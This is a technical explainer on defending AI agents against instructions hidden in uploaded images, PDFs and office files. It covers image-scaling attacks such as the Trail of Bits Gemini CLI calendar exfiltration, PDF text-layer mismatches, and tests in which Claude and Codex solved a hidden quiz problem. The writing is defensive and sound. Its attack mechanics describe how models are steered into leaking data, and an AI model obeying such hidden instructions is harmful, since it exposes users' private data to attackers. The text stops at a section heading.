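# Protecting multimodal AI systems from hidden instructions in uploaded images, audio and video

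## How an uploaded image can lead to an unintended action

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text or tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for other software to do something, such as send an email or search a database. An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Companies now offer agents that read invoices, review program code and manage calendars, and many of these agents accept files that someone other than the user made.

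In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model should only process, and the model follows them. In an image, the attacker can hide an instruction so that it reaches the model but a person looking at the file is unlikely to notice it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes a list of the main security risks in language-model applications, includes such hidden instructions in its definition of prompt injection. The list's 2026 edition covers images, audio, video and inputs that the user may never see, as Vivian notes in *AI 黑魔法（10）* (2026).

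The harm a hidden instruction can do depends largely on the tools the model can use. Suppose a company gives its staff an expenses assistant that can query expense records, file claims and send email. An employee uploads a photo of a restaurant receipt and asks the assistant to file it. Ordinarily, the model reads the merchant, date and total, checks for a duplicate, files the claim and emails the employee a confirmation. A hidden instruction in the photo could at worst produce a wrong or misleading answer if the assistant had no tools, but with them it could also put a false amount into the accounts, or fetch a colleague's records and email them to a stranger. Security specialists call that last outcome exfiltration, which means moving private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

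### How a picture joins the text of a request

A language model computes with numbers, so software has to convert everything the user supplies. It splits the typed request into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that the model learned in training. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how pictures are also converted into vectors for Meta's Llama 4. Software first resizes the picture, divides it into tiles and adjusts the pixel values to a standard range. A vision encoder, a neural network for images, then produces a vector for each small patch of the picture. For example, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels contains 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches if each patch is 14 by 14 pixels. A final step projects the image vectors into the same space as the text vectors.

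The typed request contains placeholders at the point where the picture belongs, with markers at the beginning and end. Software swaps the placeholders for the patch vectors. The model therefore receives a single sequence of the form

(t₁, …, tₖ, v₁, …, vₘ, tₖ₊₁, …, tₙ)

where each t comes from text, each v comes from the picture, and all of them have the same length. At every position the model assigns weights to other positions and mixes in their contents accordingly. The weights depend on what the vectors contain, and a patch can receive as much weight as a word. NVIDIA gives the example of a patch showing the word "STOP" on a road sign, whose vector lies close to the vector for the typed word. That closeness lets the model read a receipt. It also lets the model read an instruction that someone has written on the receipt.

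The markers around the picture provide some separation, because developers can train a model to treat whatever lies between them as material to examine. But a marker is one more vector in the sequence. The model learns how it should influence the result, and no rule in the arithmetic enforces the separation. The model computes the probability of each piece of output from the whole sequence, so a change among the v's can alter a tool call just as a change among the t's can. A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's data through separate channels, so that the database never executes the data as a command, but a vision-language model has no separate channel for data.

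People often want an assistant to act on writing in an image, such as the printed notes on a form or the steps in a photographed manual, so training a model to ignore all such writing would not help. Whether the model should follow an instruction in an image depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model cannot determine either from the pixels alone. Software outside the model can keep a provenance label, which records where a piece of data came from and how much to trust it. The label protects the system only if that software also uses it to decide which actions to allow.

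*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small test from November 2026 in which Howard gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version of the file held an extra problem that was not visible on the rendered page but was in the text that software extracts from a PDF. Both assistants solved it. Howard reports that the models recognised something peculiar about the document and went ahead anyway, which suggests that a model that can spot an odd instruction may still follow it. The extra problem was harmless, and one quiz is little evidence of how often assistants would comply with something dangerous.

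### The stages from upload to output

The model is one component in a longer chain. Products arrange these components differently, and some have no screening, but the receipt assistant illustrates the general pattern.

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The employee's file and typed request | The stored file, with its name and declared type |
| Decoding | The bytes of the file | A grid of pixels, sometimes with embedded text and metadata |
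| Resizing | The full-size grid | A smaller copy, or several tiles, in dimensions the model accepts |
| Screening | The original file, the resized copy or text taken from either | The same material, a warning or a refusal |
| Model | The developer's instructions, the typed request and the picture as vectors | A reading of the receipt |
| Planning | That reading, the list of tools and any earlier results | A reply, or a proposed tool call |
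| Tool call | The name of a tool and its arguments | A result, such as matching expense records, which returns to the model |
| Output | The finished reply, with any links or images in it | What the employee sees, and any data that leaves with it |

In most agents, the same model reads and plans. The table lists reading and planning separately because a designer can separate them and place a check between them.

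The picture may change at any of the early stages. As Vivian points out, a person may upload a full-size photo while the model receives a thumbnail, or read a typeset PDF while the model receives text without colour or position. Some systems also send the filename and description fields along with the pixels. Others use OCR (optical character recognition) to extract words from the picture and pass them on as ordinary text. A screening tool that inspects the original photo may therefore approve something different from what the model receives. Making the tool stricter does not fix that mismatch and tends to raise the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags.

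This process can repeat, because the result of one tool call goes back to the model, which may then propose another. According to the documentation for Gemini CLI, Google's program for using its Gemini models from a text terminal, tools can return images and audio as well as text, and the program sends them to the model. If the receipt assistant could open attachments in old expense records, a picture could reach the model through a tool without going through the checks applied to uploads.

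### From the first cases to a working theft

Attacks made public in 2023 showed that a model could follow text hidden in an image, and that injected instructions could make an assistant leak data. Vivian recounts that in October, Riley Goodside gave a multimodal model an image of white text on a white background, and the model did what the invisible text directed. The first prompt injection against Google's Bard assistant after it gained access to users' personal documents was also reported that year. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how instructions in a shared document led Bard to put earlier data into the web address of an image, so that loading the image would send the data out. Google said it had fixed the flaw. Willison considered such attacks inevitable wherever a system has access to private data and is exposed to untrusted input.

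No private data was accessible in Goodside's example, and the Bard attack used a text document rather than an image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an attack in which a harmless-looking image, given to Gemini CLI, caused a user's calendar data to be sent out by email.

The researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications such as calendars and mail. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which programs called MCP servers offer tools to a model. The user uploaded an image that looked benign at full size. The software then downscaled it, computing each pixel of a smaller copy from some of the original pixels, and an instruction became legible in the copy. The terminal showed no preview, so the user did not see the copy the model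 received. The model received the instruction with the rest of the request and called Zapier's tools. Gemini CLI ran those calls without asking the user, and data from Google Calendar went to the attacker's email address.

The user saw no approval prompt because Trail of Bits had applied Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI, which switched on an option named "trust". According to Gemini CLI's documentation, this option is off by default, and turning it on removes every confirmation for the server it applies to. Any action Zapier offered could therefore run without further approval from the user, including actions unrelated to the picture.

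Trail of Bits also achieved image-scaling injections on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workbench for developers) and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model worked from the smaller one, so even a careful user would not have seen the image the model received. In a terminal, the victim sees no rescaled image at all, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*. The demonstrations show that the attack worked in the summer of 2025, but not how reliably, because they don't include an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal). Trail of Bits also released an open-source tool for making such images, which lowers the skill an imitator needs.

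### Which controls would have broken the chain

The attack could first have been stopped at upload. If Gemini CLI had rejected oversized images instead of downscaling them, the model would have received the same pixels as the user, and the hidden text would never have formed. Trail of Bits recommends this approach. Where a product has to resize images, the firm recommends showing users the copy the model will receive, including in terminals and programming interfaces. A preview would have revealed this instruction to anyone who looked at it, though people who upload forty receipts at once may not check each one.

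Screening the smaller copy could have caught the hidden text. OCR on the original would probably have found nothing, because the text was not legible there.

A confirmation prompt would have interrupted the sequence at the tool call. With "trust" off, Gemini CLI asks before it runs a tool, and the user can allow the call once, always allow that tool or server, or cancel. Someone who had only uploaded a picture would have had good reason to refuse a request to email calendar entries. This control also depends on the user's attention. If the user had earlier picked "always allow" for the server, the tool would have run without confirmation, as it did in the demonstration. Removing a tool is more reliable. Gemini CLI lets users exclude individual tools from a server, and an example in its documentation excludes the one that sends Gmail messages. Without any tool that could send data to an outsider,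 the calendar would have stayed private even if the model had obeyed the hidden instruction.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes how Gemini declines to display images from external addresses and checks links for signs of danger. These measures address the method used against Bard, in which data was sent out through the address of an image. Controls on the final reply would have come too late in the Trail of Bits case, because the data was sent through an authorised email tool before there was a reply to check.

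Trail of Bits regards limits on actions as the strongest of these defences. It recommends that text in an image should not be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit consent. Such limits protect more broadly because a limit on email, for example, applies however the instruction got in. A ban on downscaling stops only instructions that depend on downscaling, not those in faint text or a PDF's text layer.

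### Google's position and what has changed since

Google (2025) described its defences for Gemini in June 2025, two months before the Trail of Bits post. In its example, Gemini in Google Docs could detect suspicious content in a file, withhold the summary and show the user a yellow notice. That example concerns a different product and predates the demonstration, so it is not a response to the Trail of Bits post.

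In July 2025 Google fixed another flaw in Gemini CLI, which the security firm Tracebit had reported. Google's disclosure team said the program's security model centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing", according to SC Media. A sandbox restricts what commands can do on the user's own computer, but Tracebit noted that Gemini CLI ran without one by default. Even with a sandbox, the calendar theft might well have succeeded, because Zapier's tools act on accounts held elsewhere and the user had already authorised those tools.

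Google's documentation for Gemini CLI treats automatic approval as the user's responsibility, advising people to use the "trust" option cautiously and only for servers they completely control. An ordinary customer does not control Zapier's server, so the configuration in the demonstration went against that advice. As a further safeguard, Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* feature blocks connections to all MCP servers when the program runs in a folder that the user has not marked as trusted. This protects someone who opens a stranger's project but does little for someone who saves a stranger's picture into their own trusted folder.

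Google has since announced, in *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*, that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers on 18 June 2026. Organisations with Standard or Enterprise licences and holders of paid API keys keep access. Everyone else moves to Antigravity CLI, the terminal program of Google's newer agent platform. The announcement lists extensions and several other features that carry over, but does not cover how the new program resizes images or whether it previews them.

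Zapier has changed its setup instructions too. Its 2026 guide has users add the server with a command in Gemini CLI and then log in. A server added this way asks for confirmation unless the command includes a separate option to trust it. A later version, Zapier's *Gemini CLI*, covers Antigravity instead. In *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass “Accept” prompt) in Antigravity?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complains that their extension asked for approval before every call to a logging tool, even after they tried to exempt it. One user's report is weak evidence about a product, but it illustrates why automatic approval keeps returning. The prompt that would have saved the calendar is a nuisance when an agent runs the same harmless tool all day.

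Trail of Bits presented the work at Black Hat Europe in a 2025 talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, and extended the argument from downscaling to other preprocessing, including audio transformations.

### Innocent users and hostile users

In the Trail of Bits case, the user was the victim. Someone else had made the file, and the agent acted on the user's own accounts. The receipt assistant faces the same threat when an employee uploads an invoice emailed by someone claiming to be a hotel. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Because these attacks used emails, they are stronger evidence that attackers intend to manipulate AI assistants than that they can do so with images.

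A hostile user, by contrast, personally sends the file to someone else's system. A dishonest contractor might submit a doctored receipt to the assistant to see other people's expense records or get an inflated claim accepted. According to Tenable's *Why Google’s Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*, anyone outside an organisation can send it an email, a calendar invitation or a file that carries adversarial instructions. The attacker may gain lasting access as well as data. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, reports a demonstration by the firm DeepKeep in which an instruction in an apparently empty picture could make a model create an extra administrator account.

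A preview helps an innocent user, who would be alarmed to find an unexpected instruction in a receipt, but it protects nobody when the user is the attacker. Asking a hostile user to confirm an action is worse than useless, so an organisation that takes files from strangers must have its own staff approve the action or restrict what the agent can do for that sender. Concealment also matters less when the user is the attacker, because the instruction only has to get past whoever reviews the file later. A hostile user who can see the assistant's replies can more easily mount an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, whereas someone who hides an instruction in an invoice for someone else to upload may never learn whether it worked.

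In July 2026, researchers showed that a harmless-looking PNG image could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data, as Sood (2026) reports in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*. The image was in a pull request, a proposed change to a software project, and the assistants checked image files less carefully than code, according to TechNews' *惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密* (2026). In this kind of attack, a hostile outsider submits the file and an honest developer asks the assistant to look at it. The developer can refuse an action only if the assistant asks for approval first.

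### Published kinds of hidden instruction

Researchers have published five broad kinds, which enter the chain at different points.

- Small or faint text is present in the original picture but easy to overlook, as in the medical images on which Clusmann and colleagues printed instructions for a 2025 study that Vivian summarises.
- Text that appears only after a transformation is illegible in the uploaded file and forms when software processes it, as in the Trail of Bits attack.
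- Optimised pixel patterns are slight changes to a picture, computed to push a model towards a chosen output, and they need not resemble writing at any size.
- Text in file layers or metadata lies outside the visible picture, as with Howard's extra algebra problem, and reaches the model when software extracts it or forwards a filename or description.
- Meaning conveyed by pictures without words relies on the model's ability to solve visual puzzles, and NVIDIA's red team used rows of simple images to make models write code and issue file commands.

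OCR has no text to extract from the last kind, and may have none to extract from optimised patterns. NVIDIA concludes that filtering incoming text is not a sufficient defence on its own, and recommends checking the model's output and requiring explicit confirmation before sensitive actions.

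## Checking and rebuilding files at upload

Web developers were checking uploaded files long before language models processed them, mainly to keep out viruses and programs disguised as pictures. The same checks remove hidden instructions stored in an image file outside the picture itself. They don't remove text within the picture, because a faint sentence on a receipt is made of pixels, just like the total.

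### From an uploaded image to a fresh copy

| Step | Hidden content it removes | Hidden content it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a short list of formats | Text fields in formats the product does not need | Anything in an accepted format |
| Check the real file type | Web pages and other text files disguised as images | Anything in a genuine image |
| Cap file size and pixel dimensions | Some text that forms only when software shrinks a large image | Text already present at full size |
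| Decode in an isolated process | None | All of it |
| Write a fresh file from the pixels, without metadata or unused layers | Captions, comments, camera data, extra frames | Visible or faint text and optimised pixel patterns |

OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* recommends allowing only the formats a business needs and warns against blocking known bad ones instead. Model providers accept far more formats than most products need. Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* lists ten document types and four image formats, while the receipt assistant could manage with JPEG and PNG. SVG is a good format to leave out because an SVG file is a text file of drawing instructions, with title and description fields that don't have to appear in the picture. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) describes a test pipeline that extracts both fields and treats them as document text.

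An attacker can set both a file's extension and the type that the sender's software declares, so neither is good evidence of what the file contains. Checking the first few bytes usually identifies the format, but according to OWASP, attackers can easily get around that check too. The UK's Department for Education tells developers to check both the extension and the contents before processing a file. A stricter test is to decode the file as its expected format and reject it if decoding fails.

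A cap on file size does not limit the number of pixels, because compression lets a small file unpack into a very large image. At one byte each for red, green and blue, an image of 8,000 by 8,000 pixels takes up 192 million bytes of memory. OWASP therefore advises applying the limit to the decompressed size. Claude accepts images of up to 8,000 pixels a side and 10 MB each, according to Anthropic's *Vision* guide. A product that handles only receipts can set a lower limit, which also helps against text that appears when an image is resized.

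Decoders are complicated programs, and a flaw in one can let a crafted image run code on the server. LIMSWiki's *Web Application Security Guide/File upload vulnerabilities* notes that this risk extends to the image library a site uses to clean its uploads. Decoding should therefore run in an isolated process with no network access or passwords, and with strict limits on memory and time. The process receives the file and returns only a grid of pixels.

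Another program then writes a new file from that grid, leaving out metadata and leftover data. Phones often record a photo's rotation in its metadata, so the software has to rotate the picture before dropping that record. A picture with transparent areas can look different on white and on black, so the software should flatten it onto one background and use that copy for both the user and the model. With an animation, the user can see frames that the model doesn't. Claude uses only the first frame, and OpenAI accepts only GIFs without animation. If the new file contains a single frame, the user and the model see the same one.

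An instruction in small print is ordinary picture content, so rewriting the image reproduces it. OWASP's guidance states that rewriting "destroys any kind of malicious content injected in an image", which is reasonable for program code hidden in a file but too broad for this purpose. A lossless format such as PNG also preserves optimised pixel patterns exactly. Lossy compression alters pixel values slightly, but it has to keep the receipt's own small print legible, so it will usually keep an attacker's small print legible too.

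OpenAI and Anthropic state that their models receive no metadata from images, and OpenAI adds that its models do not process original filenames. These statements cover only what the providers do. Vivian observes that if a product itself forwards a photo's description field to the model, an attacker who controls that field does not have to alter the picture.

### Why PDFs and office documents are harder

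A photo decodes into one grid of pixels, but a PDF holds both instructions for drawing each page and information about which characters the drawings represent. Search, copying and screen readers depend on the character information. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that the PDF standard does not require the drawings and the character information to agree. Software may therefore extract text that no page shows, extract a different word from the one on the page, or read columns in the wrong order.

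In Howard's test of November 2026, Claude and Codex both solved an algebra problem that was only in the text layer of a PDF quiz, the part that software extracts. Howard also gave them a plain version that looked the same, with five problems and an optional challenge on the page, and neither assistant added a sixth problem to its answers. Each assistant received each version in a fresh session with the same neutral request. With the altered version, Claude noted in its answer sheet that the sixth problem was missing from the printed page and included it "for completeness". Codex wrote in its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI as content rather than instructions, but still gave the solution.

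The altered quiz also contained hidden requests to name the model, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from a film, but neither assistant visibly complied with them. Only the addition that resembled the user's own task worked. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, but an extra line on an invoice would resemble an expenses assistant's task just as closely.

Such text can reach a model through the providers' own PDF processing. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system converts every page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same arrangement for models with vision, and the image detail setting does not affect the extracted text. Google's *Document understanding* describes a similar arrangement from Gemini 3 onwards. A developer who passes a PDF through any of these interfaces therefore passes its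 text layer too. Having both the images and the text may have allowed Claude to notice the mismatch.

In March 2026 Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services with 25 kinds of mismatch between page and text. They counted a service as exposed to a mismatch if the concealed version affected its answer in at least one of ten calls. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 of the 25 through its programming interface, the fewest of any service, and GPT-5.4 to 21, the most. GPT-5.4's count fell to 17 when accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15, as were the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.7 in a further comparison, which suggests that the document software they share mattered more than the capability of the model. The planted text contained false statements but no instructions, so these figures don't measure how often a model would obey concealed instructions.

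Office files have the same weakness. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used extraction programs and found 19 places in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files where at least one program read text that people cannot see. In another 12 places, programs dropped text that people can see. An attacker may not even need hidden text. Excel can display a stored value of 1,000,000 as $1,000, a common way of showing figures in thousands, and many extractors pass on the larger number. An expenses assistant could then pay out a thousand times what a manager had approved. In Li's tests, mismatches of this kind misled ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, as well as three of four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials.

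### Reading the text layer, the page or both

Li estimates that reading only a document's text layer costs about a hundredth as much as rendering the pages and having a vision-language model read them. But plain text omits the colour, size and position that would show a passage was invisible. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) gave the extracted text to PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for injected instructions, and it caught 25% of the altered files. Their own detector, which also examined how each PDF drew its text, caught 971 of 973 altered files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones (4%).

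The second result is less impressive than it looks because the training and test files came from the same generator and were all synthetic single pages. The researchers also tested hiding methods that they had left out of training. For one of these methods, the detector scored the altered file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They did not test adaptive attacks.

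A product can avoid the text layer by turning every page into an image, discarding the original and giving the model only the images. Howard's sixth problem would then have reached neither assistant. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against such mismatches if a product applies it consistently. Gemini 3's web chat seemed to work this way at first, since none of the 25 mismatches affected it in files of 1, 40 or 80 pages. When the researchers padded the files to 120 pages, 21 of the mismatches affected it. They suspect that the service switches to text extraction on long documents to save money, and it gives users no sign of the change. A product that relies on page images should split or refuse documents above its page limit, because switching to extraction would let the mismatches affect the model again.

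When a document is converted to page images, the model may misread a small digit that text extraction would have copied exactly, and faint text survives just as it does in a photo. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may also display the same office file differently, so whoever approves the document should look at the rendered pages that go to the model.

Comparing the page with the text layer suits products that need exact text or tamper detection. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that first searches the text layer for passages resembling instructions to a model. It then renders the small area of the page where each passage should appear, runs OCR on that area and looks for words missing from the image. The tool found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that had one. It raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, a rate of about 0.09%.

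The perfect score probably overstates how well the tool works, since Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching for phrases close to those on the tool's own list. The tool also compares only the passages flagged by its initial search for suspicious phrases, so it would probably miss Howard's sixth problem, which reads like any other algebra question. Comparing every passage would fix this but would take longer and turn more OCR mistakes into false alarms. Even when comparing only flagged passages, PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop.

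Faster checks look for the structures in a file that make a mismatch possible. Liu and Ming's scanner took under 0.3 seconds per PDF, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. It recognised all 25 of their mismatches, but they had written its rules for exactly those cases. Its font rule also flagged 6.8% of 4,722 published academic papers, so refusing every flagged file would turn away ordinary papers. A flag is more useful for choosing which files to render.

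Li's tool for office files, Prism, uses the rules of the file format to work out which text is visible and how each number should appear. It passes only the visible text and displayed numbers to the model, and takes about half a millisecond per document. If the rules don't determine what a person would see, Prism sends the file to a slower check that renders it. This approach could suit a spreadsheet with thousands of rows, which would take a lot of computation to read as images.

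### Labelling the file and everything made from it

Upload is a good time to attach a provenance label to a file, because information about how it arrived is still available. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) describes a program that intercepts each incoming item and labels it with its source, trust level, modality (such as text or image) and an identifier. A separate ledger stores these records with a short fingerprint of the content, so that later components can look them up.

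If an employee uploads an invoice that a hotel sent by email, the label would give the source as an outside email, the trust level as low, the modality as image and the identifier as, say, 4071. The employee has logged in and is allowed to upload files, but someone else wrote this one, so the login should not raise the trust level. If the software cannot tell who wrote a file, it should treat the file as coming from a stranger.

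The system soon has more than the invoice to keep track of, such as its filename, a caption and the text that OCR extracts. Each of these needs its own record, which points back to item 4071 and copies its trust level. When software combines several items, the result should take the lowest level among them:

trust(result) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

A summary that draws on both the invoice and the company's travel policy therefore has low trust, even though the policy alone has high trust.

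If derived text does not inherit the file's label, the record of where it came from is lost. OCR turns a sentence in a picture into a plain string of characters that, without a label, looks the same as something the employee typed. A model-written caption carries the same risk, since the model may have copied or obeyed an instruction in the image. Filenames are easier to deal with. OWASP advises replacing them with random names, mainly to protect the server's file system, and this also removes any message in the name. If the product keeps the original name to show to the user, that name should carry the file's label and stay out of the model's input.

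In Syed and colleagues' design, classifiers set the trust level by examining the content. An attacker who gets an instruction past the classifiers would therefore also get it a high trust score. It is safer to set the level by the file's origin and let classifiers lower it but never raise it.

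## Resizing images without changing what they say

An image that has passed the upload checks is often still too large for the model, so software shrinks it. A phone photo of a receipt may measure 4,000 pixels along its longer side, while some models take in at most 1,600. Usually the smaller copy shows the same receipt with less detail. But in the 2025 Gemini CLI demonstration, the smaller copy of an image showed an instruction that was not legible in the original. Developers can largely prevent this form of attack by choosing a better resizing method. But in November 2026, researchers published tests of pictures whose hidden text survives careful resizing.

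### Why a smaller copy can look different

Nearest neighbour, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies one original pixel for each new one and ignores the pixels around it. Suppose a row of 16 pixels is reduced to four by copying every fourth pixel. If those four are black and the other twelve are white, the original row looks pale grey from a distance, but the copy is solid black.

Engineers call this effect aliasing, and it can occur in any signal that is sampled too sparsely. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, capturing a pattern reliably requires sampling at least twice as often as its finest detail repeats. Stripes that repeat every four pixels therefore need a sample at least every two pixels. With fewer samples, many different originals can produce the same copy. Aliasing often appears by accident, as wavy bands in a photo of a striped shirt. An attacker can cause it deliberately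 by changing only the pixels that the software will sample.

In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced image-scaling attacks to this effect. Xiao and colleagues had introduced the attacks a year earlier against image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "dog". An attacker has to make the small copy show what they want while keeping the full-size image innocent-looking. Hiding the changes gets harder as more pixels need changing, so the danger depends on how much of the original the resizing software uses.

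### Checking how much of the original counts

Most resizing methods combine several original pixels into each new one, using a window, or kernel, that sets which pixels count and how much. Let β be the scaling ratio, the original size divided by the new size, and let σ be the width of the kernel in original pixels. The kernel moves β pixels along for each new pixel. If β is larger than σ, the software skips the pixels between one kernel position and the next.

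Quiring and colleagues give an upper bound on r, the share of original pixels that the software uses:

r ≤ (σh σv) / (βh βv)

The letters h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. Each new pixel uses at most σh × σv original pixels, and there is one new pixel for every βh × βv original pixels. If the right-hand side is greater than 1, neighbouring windows overlap and some pixels count more than once.

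A developer can use this bound to check a resizer. Reducing an image from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 gives β = 4 in both directions, or 16 original pixels for each new one. Nearest neighbour uses one of the 16, about 6%, so an attacker who controls those one million pixels out of 16 million controls the whole copy. A bilinear kernel with a fixed width of two pixels uses at most 4 of the 16, or 25%. Area averaging uses a kernel β pixels wide, so it covers all 16.

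| Method | Kernel width σ | Share used, 4,000 to 1,000 pixels | Share used, 8,000 to 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic, fixed width | 4 | Up to 100%, unequal weights | 25% |
| Area averaging | β | 100%, equal weights | 100%, equal weights |
| Bilinear, widening with the ratio | 2β | 100%, overlapping windows | 100%, overlapping windows |

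The last column matters because the attacker chooses the size of the upload. If a kernel has a fixed width and leaves gaps, doubling each side of the image cuts the share to a quarter. A cap on upload dimensions therefore helps even if the product still shrinks images.

In the bicubic row, the kernel can reach every pixel at a ratio of four, but those near its centre carry most of the weight. Trail of Bits exploited that imbalance, so a developer should check the weights as well as the share of pixels the kernel reaches.

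Libraries also implement the same method differently, so developers can't tell from its name how much of an image it uses. Quiring and colleagues read the code of three libraries. OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 kept the bilinear kernel two pixels wide whatever the ratio, while Pillow 6.0 widened it with the ratio. In the example above, bilinear scaling therefore used a quarter of the image in OpenCV and TensorFlow and all of it in Pillow. Pillow widened every kernel except nearest neighbour, which was then its default when a program called it directly. Code should therefore name the method, and developers should repeat the check when they upgrade the library.

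### Resizing methods that resist sparse changes

Area averaging divides the original image into blocks and replaces each block with a single pixel, the unweighted average of the block. Shrinking an image by a factor of four in each dimension makes each block 16 pixels, so turning one black pixel white in a black block raises the result by only a sixteenth of the full range. To turn the new pixel white, an attacker has to change all 16, which is easy to see in the original. Reading every pixel takes longer than sampling a few, and equal weights can blur fine detail such as the small print on a receipt.

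Kernels that widen with the scaling ratio protect slightly differently, because their windows overlap. Each original pixel affects several new ones, so a change that gives one new pixel the value an attacker wants also gives its neighbours the wrong values.

Some products can't change their resizer, perhaps because a model depends on it. For these, Quiring and colleagues designed a selective median filter that runs before the resizer. It finds the pixels that the resizer will use and replaces each with the median, or middle value, of the pixels in a window around it. The window's width and height are twice the scaling ratio in each direction, so it measures 8 by 8 pixels at a ratio of four. The filter leaves out the other pixels in the window that the resizer will use. A few extreme values barely change a median, so an attacker has to alter about half of the window, on average, to set the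 median to a chosen value. The filter also repairs the picture, whereas averaging leaves faint traces of the attack in the resized copy. Its running time grows with the square of the ratio. A faster variant picks a random pixel from the window instead, but it lowers image quality somewhat.

The researchers tested these defences in 2020 on VGG19, a classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. They also asked 36 people what they could see in the full-size attack images. Participants missed most attack images with the fixed kernels of OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded five, but they always noticed the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

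Two attacks designed for area averaging always produced the desired small copy, but they also always visibly ruined the full-size image. The median filter stopped all the ordinary attacks and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. On harmless images, it left the answer unchanged at least 98.9% of the time. Adaptive attacks on the filter began to mislead the classifier only when they could rewrite about 40% of each window, and even rewriting 20% left clear traces.

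These results are now mainly of historical interest. The attackers wanted to replace one whole picture with another, such as a cat with a dog. A short line of text changes much less of a picture, so a person might miss the kind of traces that revealed a full replacement.

### Attacks on the resizer and the model together

A defence can block a picture-for-picture swap without removing the weakness behind it. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) combined the resizer's blind spots with adversarial examples, slight pixel changes that push a classifier towards a wrong answer. They tested five defences: the median filter, its random variant and three detectors from other researchers. Against four of the five, the combined attack was still stronger than an attack on the classifier alone.

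In one test on the classifier ResNet-50, with a fixed limit on how much the image could change, attacking the classifier alone succeeded 53% of the time. Attacking through an unprotected resizer raised that to 90%. The median filter lowered it to 67%, removing only part of the attacker's advantage.

The median filter fell short because an attacker can shift a median slightly by changing only a few pixels. Turning a cat into a dog requires large changes in brightness, so the attacker must rewrite the many pixels in each window whose values lie between the old median and the new one. An adversarial example needs only slight changes, so few pixels lie in between. The random filter withstood the attack because, averaged over many draws, it gives every pixel in the window the same weight. Gao and colleagues conclude that products should use resizing methods that are robust by design, such as area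 averaging, instead of adding a filter to a weak method. This removes the extra help the attacker gets from resizing, but the classifier itself remains as vulnerable as before, which in this test meant 53%.

Prevention also doesn't show whether anyone tried an attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares ways to detect attempts. One group of methods checks the image's frequency spectrum, where changes at regular intervals show up as peaks in predictable places. Another compares the image's pixels with those of a processed copy, such as one cleaned with a median filter or shrunk and enlarged again.

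Each detector's threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1%. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best frequency check classified every image correctly, and the median-filter comparison was 99.8% accurate. When the attack changed only a small area, accuracy fell to 90% for the best frequency check and 76% for the best pixel comparison, compared with 50% for guessing. The test patterns were small shapes added to mislead a classifier, but an instruction in the corner of a receipt would also occupy a small area.

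The order reversed when attackers knew about the detector. One revised attack reduced the best frequency check to 62% accuracy while still misleading the classifier 99% of the time, though the images lost some brightness and contrast. Quiring, Müller and Rieck expect the pixel comparisons to hold up better, because enlarging a small copy cannot hide what shrinking has revealed. They base this mostly on how resizing works and on the 2020 tests of the filters. Their evaluation left out Gao and colleagues' combined attack. They recommend using both kinds of check alongside a robust resizer.

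### Hidden text that survives averaging

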